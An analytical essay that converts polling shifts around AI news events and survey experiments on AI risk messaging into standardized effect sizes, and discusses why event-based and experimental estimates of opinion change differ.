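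standardized effect = Φ⁻¹(share after) − Φ⁻¹(share before)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the point on the bell curve below which a share p of people lie. In YouGov's polls around the OpenAI board crisis, 46% were concerned in April 2023 and 43% in November. The quantiles are −0.10 and −0.18, so average concern fell by 0.08 standard deviations. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point equals about 0.025 standard deviations.

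The comparison of daily worry before and after the extinction statement needs another formula, because Rethink Priorities summarized it as a probability of superiority of 52%. That measure compares two randomly chosen people, and the gap between them varies more than either person's own level does. The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and

standardized effect = √2 × Φ⁻¹(probability of superiority) = 1.414 × 0.050 = 0.07

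Applied to an event, these formulas give only the size of a change. They can't tell whether the event caused it.

### Headlines about existential risk

No published experiment appears to have used the extinction statement as its treatment. In April 2023, YouGov ran a small experiment on question wording that involved the pause letter. Support for a pause was 0.10 standard deviations higher when the question mentioned the letter, but the margin of error was more than twice that difference.

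*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much larger experiments that used news about the same danger. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

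The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophic harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation between 1 and 1.25, so the standardized effect is 0.22 to 0.28 in the first study and 0.20 to 0.25 in the third. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 2, which occurs if half the participants answer 1 and half answer 5, and it would reduce the first study's effect to 0.14.

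The third study also used a ten-point scale and found a weaker effect, 0.31 points. With a standard deviation of about 2.5, that is a standardized effect of 0.12. Its p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.6 points, and the result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Chance could explain why the two scales gave different results, so the true effect is probably between 0.1 and 0.3.

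The outcome was how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. This is not quite the same as worry, or even expected risk, because someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. After the first study, the researchers noticed that the question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about each.

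The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hinted at distraction. In the third study, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A single before-and-after poll about a news event has no repeat study to check its result against.

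Other experiments compared different messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public responds more to nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than to extinction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that messages about AI's environmental costs increased Americans' support for regulation, and that a scientist was about as persuasive as a journalist. If the messenger also matters little in warnings about extinction, the signatures of famous researchers may have done more to get the 2023 warnings into the news than to persuade readers.

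The closest match for the DeepSeek story is a much older experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report. Americans read messages about an AI arms race with China, and most of the messages did little to change their preferences. The exception, a message about the risks of such a race, reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%.

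### Trying a chatbot

Two experiments tested how using a chatbot affects people's opinions about AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age Britons three tasks in July 2023: improving a harshly worded email, judging two texts about a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 randomly chosen people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked both groups about AI.

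In the group without ChatGPT, 48.8% agreed that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. The share was 10.2 points lower in the group with ChatGPT, a standardized effect of −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to −0.10). Support for government limits on some uses of AI was 66.6% in the group without ChatGPT and 8.3 points lower in the group with it, an effect of −0.22. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative, so they are unlikely to have reached this result by analyzing the data to fit their expectations.

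The participants differed from the general British public because, for privacy reasons, Haslberger and colleagues could recruit only people who already had a ChatGPT account. YouGov had asked 34,211 people that spring and found 5,350 with accounts. About two-thirds of the final sample were men and nearly four-fifths had a degree, although weighting for such imbalances didn't change the results. Many participants were still beginners, and 23% said they never used their account. The researchers expect a larger effect on complete newcomers, but people who had avoided ChatGPT might also have reacted less favorably.

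*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when fewer people had tried a chatbot. Some participants were randomly assigned to have a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Those who did were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more and were more critical of its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in medicine, but their attitudes to more abstract or speculative uses did not measurably change.

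That does not contradict the British result. With 110 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/110) = 0.38. A study of this size would fail to detect an effect of 0.26 about half the time.

The Danish panel's result is harder to reconcile with the British experiment. In the British experiment, ChatGPT use increased the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks from 48.9% to 56.4%, a standardized effect of 0.19. Isaksen and colleagues asked Danes a similar question about AI in healthcare. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who saw net benefits fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who had tried ChatGPT and by 0.16 among those who had not. The difference of 0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so an effect as large as the British one was unlikely in Denmark in 2024. But Danes may think differently about AI in healthcare than about AI in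 general, and they chose for themselves whether to try ChatGPT.

### An evening at Harvard

People who listen to an hour of argument about extinction hear far more of the case than a headline can give them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard University book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and audience questions followed. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered anonymous surveys both before and after the event.

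Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They were asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. The share who put the probability at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, or 0.21 standard deviations.

This was not an experiment, because everyone heard the talk. Other news is unlikely to explain a change within about an hour, but people may have felt they should give a higher number after the talk, or reconsidered because they were asked the same question again. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 26% in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll.

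The talk seems to have raised newcomers' estimates most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, so listeners who found the arguments new and convincing may have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

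*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a larger study, also weakened by having no group that read nothing. Its 1,794 American, British and Australian participants became more concerned after reading any of several stories about harm from AI. Comparing the stories is more informative than this overall rise, because all readers answered the same questions twice. Stories about an identifiable victim raised concern significantly more than statistics did.

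### Events and experiments side by side

In the table, a positive number means more concern about AI or less acceptance of it. The first ten rows are changes in polls around an event, the next five are randomized comparisons, and the last is the Harvard survey.

| What changed | Time between measurements | Raw result | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, United States: more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 7½ months | 38% to 52% | 0.36 |
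| ChatGPT, Switzerland: AI decisions "not acceptable at all" (Baumann and colleagues) | 17 months | 23.9% to 30.1% | 0.19 |
| Extinction statement, United States: worry in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | 7 weeks | Probability of superiority 52% | 0.07 |
| Extinction statement, Britain: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | 15 months | 7% to 17% | 0.52 |
| Board crisis: concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 7½ months | 46% to 43% | −0.08 |
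| DeepSeek R1: same question (YouGov) | 3 months | 36% to 37% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1: negative effects on society (YouGov) | 3 months | 34% to 40% | 0.16 |
| September 2026: more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 6 months | 55% to 53% | −0.05 |
| September 2026: names AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | About 9 months | 24% to 34% | 0.29 |
| September 2026: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | About 3 years | 42% to 61% | 0.48 |
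| Question mentions the pause letter: support for a pause (YouGov) | Same survey | 57% and 61% | 0.10 |
| Headlines on existential risk: AI's capability to cause it, five-point scale (Hoes and Gilardi, first study) | Same survey | +0.28 points | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| The same, ten-point scale (Hoes and Gilardi, third study) | Same survey | +0.31 points | About 0.12 |
| Using ChatGPT: AI is a serious threat to humanity (Haslberger and colleagues) | Same survey | 48.8% and 38.6% | −0.26 |
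| Using ChatGPT: government should limit AI (Haslberger and colleagues) | Same survey | 66.6% and 58.3% | −0.22 |
| Harvard talk: probability of catastrophe at least 40% (Kestin and Soares) | About an hour | 57% to 65% | 0.21 |

### Where the conversion misleads

The largest number in the table, 0.52 for Britain, is also one of the least reliable. Few people lie at the far end of a bell curve, so the threshold has to move a long way to add even a few points to a small share. A rise from 45% to 55% converts to 0.25, while the British rise from 7% to 17% converts to twice as much. Rounding also affects small shares more, and because YouGov rounded its percentages, the British figure could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.58.

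The formula also assumes that people compare their concern about AI with a fixed threshold. This assumption fails when they have to name three causes of extinction, as in YouGov's British question and the Existential Risk Observatory's American one, because whether they name AI then also depends on how they rate the other threats.

Even an ordinary question can convert to several different numbers, depending on which answers a researcher counts. The choice matters when the bell curve changes shape instead of simply sliding along. In YouGov's polls around the board crisis, concern fell by 0.04 if one counts only "very concerned", by 0.08 if one adds "somewhat concerned", and by 0.22 if one counts the people who were not at all concerned. At Harvard, agreement with the extinction statement rose by 0.27 if one counts everyone who agreed, but by 0.42 if one counts only those who agreed strongly.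 A researcher who can choose the cutoff after seeing the data can easily make an event look important.

The formula converts a difference between two pollsters' results in the same way as a change in opinion. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of American adults agreed with the extinction statement. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters from that July in which 70% agreed. The formula converts this gap to 0.30, which is larger than any of the randomized effects, but nothing suggests that Americans had changed their minds within weeks. Among the people in Rethink Priorities' survey who either agreed or disagreed, 69% agreed, so the answer options alone might explain the gap.

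Putting outcomes on one scale also doesn't make them equivalent. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations in the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe may be easier to produce than the same rise in daily worry, and it may matter less for how people vote. The standard deviation also depends on the sample. The same change in scale points is a larger standardized effect in a group of people who mostly agree with one another.

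The most serious problem is that the measured changes may include rises that the events did not cause. The figure of 0.48 for American liberals covers three years. Removing the rise that probably came before the September warnings leaves 0.15 to 0.20, and even that can be attributed to the warnings only if YouGov conducted its interviews after they appeared. The same adjustment reduces the Existential Risk Observatory's 0.29 to 0.17, which is within sampling error. In Britain, a steady rise would have added about one point in the seven weeks before the June 2023 poll. That converts to 0.04, close to the 0.07 measured in the United States over the same weeks.

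### How large the changes were

Standardized effects range from −0.05 to 0.16 in the event rows that span six months or less. The headline and chatbot experiments produced effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in either direction. A few minutes with headlines or a chatbot therefore shifted participants' answers about as much as national opinion shifted during some of the biggest AI stories of these years, and often more.

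If the DeepSeek story had raised every American's concern by 0.25, near the top of the range for Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, the share concerned that AI would end the human race would have risen from 36% to about 46%. YouGov measured 37%, so an effect that large is unlikely unless other news pushed concern down. An effect of 0.12 would have raised the share to only 41%, a rise the poll could not reliably distinguish from no change.

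The polls are therefore too noisy to show that every event had a smaller effect than the experiments. The margin of error is about 0.14 for the DeepSeek comparison and 0.13 for Quinnipiac University's. For daily worry around the extinction statement, it is roughly 0.07, so the upper limit of the change is about 0.14, below the five-point estimates for the headlines. This is the clearest case of a smaller change around an event, but worry and AI's capability are different outcomes.

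Real events can shift opinion as much as the experiments do. Goebel and colleagues attributed a rise in German concern about the environment to the Fukushima accident, and that rise converts to 0.17 standard deviations. Over a longer period, opinion about AI moved further than in any of the randomized studies. Pew Research Center's surveys show a rise of 0.36 standard deviations between December 2022 and August 2023, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

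Opinion also moved in opposite directions. Britons who used ChatGPT for half an hour became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, while Americans grew more concerned about AI during the months when tens of millions of people first tried ChatGPT.

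## Why events and survey experiments give different answers

Political scientists noticed this mismatch long before pollsters asked much about AI. Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk (2007), in *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined*, observed that researchers who find an effect in a survey usually conclude that it matters in real-world politics. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, tested that assumption. They gave some Americans a piece of news in a survey, waited for journalists to report the same news to everyone else, and compared the effects.

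### The Medicare warning and the citizenship test

The news concerned Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, whose trustees publish financial estimates every spring. In March 2007, two polling firms showed randomly chosen respondents a short passage saying that Medicare's fund would run out in 2018 and that the fund for Social Security, the public pension program, would run out in 2040. They then asked which program would run short first. The trustees published their report on 23 April, and three days later the firms began asking the same question again. One firm went back to people who had not read the passage, and the other drew a new sample. Barabas and Jerit repeated the exercise in autumn 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test for immigrants.

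The table shows the percentage who answered the factual question correctly. The last three columns cover people who had not read the passage.

| Survey | Experiment, without and with the passage | Everyone, before and after the event | Likely to have seen the news | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare (Polimetrix) | 47 and 61 | 47 and 45 | 42 and 49 | 49 and 44 |
| Medicare (Knowledge Networks) | 35 and 58 | 35 and 38 | 42 and 52 | 33 and 33 |
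| Citizenship test (YouGov/Polimetrix) | 25 and 40 | 25 and 26 | 27 and 37 | 24 and 23 |

The passages in the experiments raised knowledge by about 15 to 22 points, but knowledge in the whole sample barely changed after the real announcements. The gap is between 14 and 19 points in each survey, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Barabas and Jerit then looked for people who had probably seen the news. In the two Polimetrix surveys, these were the 27% to 30% whose main news source had carried the story. Knowledge Networks had not asked about news sources, so the researchers used a college degree as a substitute. The difference-in-differences estimates for these groups were 13, 9 and 11 points, an average of 11, compared with 17 in the experiments. Beliefs, such as whether Medicare was in crisis, shifted by an average of 7 points in the experiments and 1 point after the real news.

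The comparison among people who saw the news is less certain than these averages suggest. In the first Medicare survey, 8 of the 13 points come from a rise among the 53 people whose news source carried the story, and the other 5 come from an unexplained fall among the remaining 110. Averaged over the three surveys, the experimental effects were about 6 points larger for both knowledge and beliefs, but the published standard errors give each gap a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 15 points. Barabas and Jerit call the differences large but statistically marginal.

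### How many people the news reaches

Every participant in an experiment is shown the message, while a news story competes with other news for people's attention. The Medicare report came out as journalists were covering the death of former Russian president Boris Yeltsin, and nearly all the stories about the report appeared within a week. Gaines and colleagues proposed an "inflation parameter" to account for how much easier it is to take in a message in a survey than in real life. This difference should make effects larger in experiments than after events. But even in a survey, about 40% of those who had just read the Medicare passage could not answer the question about it correctly.

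A simple model shows how much the size of the audience matters:

average change = (share exposed × effect on the exposed) + (share not exposed × spillover)

Spillover is the effect on people who missed the news but heard about it from others. Suppose a warning raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations among people who see it. If they tell nobody, average concern rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 when 30% of the public see the warning, and by 0.16 when 80% do. If 30% see it and their conversations raise everyone else's concern by 0.05, the average rises by 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.10.

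A rise of 0.06 is between two and three percentage points on a question that splits the public evenly. Two polls of 1,000 people each would usually miss it, but a large experiment with the same warning would easily detect an effect of 0.2.

The model helps to explain the DeepSeek results. If the news had affected every American by 0.25, as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines affected their participants, concern about extinction would have risen far more than YouGov's polls show. But only 43% of registered voters had heard of DeepSeek. If only that share of the public reacted, the average rise would be 0.11 and about 40% would be concerned, which is within sampling error of YouGov's 37%. The poll is therefore consistent with the news affecting those who heard it as strongly as the headlines affected participants in the experiments.

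The model can also explain results that point in opposite directions, because a product launch exposes people to several things at once. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT reduced the belief that AI seriously threatens humanity by 0.26 standard deviations. If a fifth of Americans had tried it by August 2023 and reacted the same way, their use would have lowered average concern by about 0.05. Pew Research Center measured a rise of 0.36, so news coverage and other influences would have had to add about 0.41. The share of users is invented and the two questions differ, but the example shows that ChatGPT could have calmed its users while the public as a whole grew more worried.

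### Repetition and conversation

A participant in an experiment usually reads a message once, alone. A person who follows a big story may see it every day for weeks and discuss it with friends, which should make an event's effect larger. Barabas and Jerit suggest that a typical experimental text is a better model of news that many outlets cover for weeks than of a routine announcement. They found 54 stories on the Medicare report and about 50 on the citizenship test, similar to the coverage of other routine government news.

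Coxon's resignation in September 2026, by contrast, received weeks of coverage. A survey experiment that shows people five headlines may well understate the effect of that much coverage on someone who follows it closely. But the hundredth article probably has less effect than the second. Dubèl and colleagues built this assumption into their Dutch study by using the logarithm of the number of articles.

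### Respondents who already know the news

Pretreatment, or exposure to a message before an experiment, can make the experiment's effect look too small. If members of the control group have already heard a warning, the researcher is comparing people who have heard it with people who have heard it again. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) showed that pretreatment could change an experiment's results, both when the researchers controlled the earlier exposure and when it came from ordinary news.

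The next table extends the invented example. It assumes that hearing the warning once raises concern by 0.2, that the effect lasts, that hearing it again adds nothing, and that there is no spillover.

| Share who heard the news | Rise in national concern | Effect in an experiment before the news | Effect in an experiment after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
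| 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The warning is equally persuasive in every row, but the later experiment shows a larger effect than the polls when the story is obscure and a smaller one when it is famous. A researcher who runs an experiment just after a famous warning and finds an effect of 0.04 could wrongly conclude that such warnings persuade hardly anyone.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, when many participants must have already heard about the pause letter or the extinction statement. Their results therefore measure the effect of five more headlines, which may be smaller than the effect of first hearing about the danger.

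Real cases may not fit the table neatly. Linos and Twist (2018) show in *Diverse Pre-Treatment Effects in Survey Experiments* that earlier exposure can lead researchers to overestimate effects as well as underestimate them. They also found that clear information was more likely than unclear information to cause pretreatment effects. If the same holds here, the one-sentence extinction statement should have affected later experiments more than the board crisis, which had no clear explanation at the time.

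### Rebuttals

News events often draw rebuttals. President Trump dismissed the September 2026 warnings within days, and many people would have heard both sides before a pollster called. Most experiments give participants only the message, so rebuttals should make an event's effect smaller than the experimental one, or even reverse it.

Barabas and Jerit suspect that competing messages weakened the effect of the real news about Medicare, but their evidence for this is poor. They point to the Knowledge Networks survey, in which the effect on knowledge was 22 points in the experiment and 9 points after the announcement. They argue that differences in exposure cannot explain the gap, because they had identified people whose news source carried the story. In that survey, however, they had identified only college graduates, many of whom presumably missed the story. In the Polimetrix survey on Medicare,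 where they did know people's news sources, the gap was only 2 points.

An experiment on a Supreme Court ruling offers better evidence. In 2012, the court upheld the individual mandate, the part of President Obama's health care law that required Americans to have insurance. Linos and Twist report in *Scholarship highlight* that support for the mandate rose after the ruling in three randomly assigned groups. It did not rise in a fourth group, whose members also read the dissenting judges' argument that the government should not force people to buy a product they don't want. Regular viewers of Fox News, which covered the dissent extensively, did not change their views either, but they had chosen the channel themselves and may have differed from other people in other ways.

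YouGov found almost no difference when it added the critics' reply to its question about the pause letter, but its samples were too small to show how much critics can reduce the effect of a warning about AI.

### Minutes and weeks

Experimenters usually measure opinions within minutes of giving people information, before they have had time to forget it. In the Medicare surveys, respondents who read the passage answered the factual question later in the same interview, while those who could have seen the real news answered it between three days and three weeks after the announcement. If effects fade, this delay makes an event's effect look weaker than an experiment's.

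In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) compared a laboratory experiment with a field experiment, using random assignment in both. They offered half of 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, $30 to come to a university laboratory. There, randomly chosen participants read four stories from the local newspaper on a screen and answered questions straight away. A random half of the other 6,000 voters received the newspaper, containing the same stories, free on Sundays. The researchers mailed all 6,000 a questionnaire after the second Sunday.

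The newspapers had significantly larger effects in the laboratory than at home. The difference shrank when the delay between reading and answering was more similar in the two settings, which suggests that time partly explains it. The researchers assigned the newspapers at random, so a confounding event cannot explain the weaker effect at home, although it could in a comparison of polls. Some households may not have opened the paper, so low attention may have contributed to the result along with fading. People who visit a laboratory may also differ from those who return a questionnaire.

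### Learning a fact without changing an opinion

After the real announcements, people who had probably seen the news learned the facts but did not measurably change their beliefs. Barabas and Jerit suggest that survey respondents think through what they read more thoroughly than they would at home. For example, among people who had read the Medicare passage, those who believed the program was in crisis were more likely to support making it more like private insurance. The researchers found no such link in the control group, or in the sample as a whole after the trustees' report.

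The evidence that beliefs stayed the same is limited because the surveys were small. Barabas and Jerit calculated that each survey had only a 38% to 54% chance of detecting an effect on beliefs as large as the one in the corresponding experiment. They put the chance that all three would miss such an effect at 17%. The surveys would be more likely to miss a smaller effect.

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) found a similar pattern for same-sex marriage. Before the court's ruling in June 2015, more than 1,600 people read different versions of an article about the case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that a favorable ruling was likely became more supportive of same-sex marriage and thought other Americans were more supportive too. Tankard and Paluck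 then followed 1,063 people through the real ruling in five survey waves. These people came to see the public as more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change.

A warning about AI could work the same way, convincing people that everyone else is worried before they become worried themselves. The polls around the AI events mostly measured people's own views, so they would have missed such a change.

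### Which events researchers study

Researchers and journalists tend to study events that were large or were followed by a shift in opinion, and they rarely report on quiet weeks. Both habits make events seem to affect opinion more than they usually do.

If a pollster asked 1,000 new people about AI every week for a year and no news story had any effect, two or three of the 52 weekly changes would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Each of those changes would be at least 4.4 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, if opinion were evenly split. Some AI news would have appeared in each of those weeks, so a journalist looking for an explanation would find a story to attribute the change to.

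Barabas and Jerit avoided this problem because they chose their events in advance. The trustees publish a report every year, and the researchers could not know whether opinion would move. They also chose fairly ordinary news, which may be why they found such small effects. The AI events with the most polling were front-page stories, so their effects should be larger than those of a typical week of AI news. To estimate the typical effect, a researcher could rank weeks by the number of articles about AI before looking at any polls, then report the change in opinion around every week above some threshold.

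Selection affects experiments too. Researchers often choose a text they expect to work, and they are less likely to publish the study if it doesn't. Published estimates of the effects of both events and experiments are therefore probably too large on average, and it is unclear which are more inflated.

### Which results to trust

The main reason to trust experiments is that participants are randomly assigned, so outside events such as a change of president or a rival headline can't affect only one group. Critics object that participants may guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers intended. In replications of five experimental designs, with more than 12,000 participants, this information did not change the experiments' measured effects.

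Even participants who don't want to please the researcher may read more carefully than usual and hear no rebuttal. Barabas and Jerit compare survey experiments to existence proofs, in that the experiments show what could happen if the whole population received a particular message. They still consider experiments useful, because the real news seemed to teach people who were likely to have seen it.

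Polls taken before and after an event measure the combined result of inattention, repetition, rebuttals and forgetting, which is usually what a government or campaign group wants to know. They also pick up the effects of everything else that happened between the two surveys. They are therefore better evidence than survey experiments of whether the public has become more worried, whatever the cause, but worse evidence of whether a warning can persuade people.

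Pollsters could connect the two by asking people whether they had heard the news. Some people will misremember, but even a rough figure would narrow the range of possible effects.

### Combining the two methods

A panel can measure an event and include an experiment at the same time. Linos and Twist did this for the ruling on the health care law and another on an Arizona immigration law, and describe the approach in *The Supreme Court, the Media, and Public Opinion* (2016). They surveyed a representative sample of Americans before the rulings and went back to the same people afterwards. In the second wave, they randomly assigned participants to four groups:

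- no information about the rulings
- a reminder of what the court had decided
- the reminder and the majority's main argument
- all of that and an argument from the dissent

The change in the group without information measures the effect of the event, as long as nothing else changed opinion at the same time. The differences between the groups in the second wave measure the effects of the prompts. Linos and Twist report that support for the individual mandate rose from 31% to 37% in the group without information. A later article on Good Authority, a political science website, gives 29% and 35%, the same six-point rise.

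The reminder of the health care ruling had almost no further effect, because most people already knew about it. Researchers who ran an experiment only after the ruling might have concluded that the court could not influence opinion. The immigration ruling received less coverage and was harder to understand. Support for the provision the court had upheld rose among people who followed the news, and reminders increased it further. Both results fit the pattern in the invented example, in which a prompt adds less when more people have already heard the news.

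Under the assumptions of that example, researchers can use the two measurements to work out the quantities they can't observe directly:

effect on a person who hears the news = change without a prompt + effect of the prompt

share who heard it = change without a prompt / effect on a person who hears the news

Suppose concern about AI rises by 4 points after a warning among people who receive no prompt, and a prompt repeating the warning adds another 8 points. Hearing the warning then raises a person's concern by 12 points, and a third of the public (4 out of 12) had heard it before the survey. This calculation fails if other news caused part of the 4-point rise, or if the prompt is more persuasive than the real coverage. Asking people whether they had heard the warning would help check the result.

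National averages can still hide opposite reactions. After the health care ruling, support for the mandate rose sharply among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. The immigration ruling provoked a backlash among Hispanics, especially those who watched Spanish-language networks that criticized it.

Researchers can also run the same experiment before and after an event. If a text has less effect afterward, the likely reason is that people have already learned its message from the news. Knowledge Networks collected data before and after the trustees' report for Barabas and Jerit, who analyzed only the earlier experiment because real coverage had affected the later respondents. For AI, researchers could test Hoes and Gilardi's headlines again and compare the effect with the one found in 2024. A smaller effect would suggest pretreatment, although it could also mean that people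 had made up their minds for other reasons.

Court rulings are easier to study than warnings because researchers know roughly when a ruling will come. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues conducted 5,489 panel interviews in waves before the court's draft opinion leaked, after the leak and after the final ruling. They could therefore distinguish opinion after the leak from opinion after the ruling. Survey teams don't know in advance when an AI researcher will resign, so a similar study of a resignation would need a panel that already answers questions about AI regularly and a team that can write a prompt within days.

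Such a panel could work with 1,500 people. If half of them received a prompt, researchers could reliably detect an effect of about 7 points by comparing the two groups' answers after the event. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 4 points, before any allowance for weighting.
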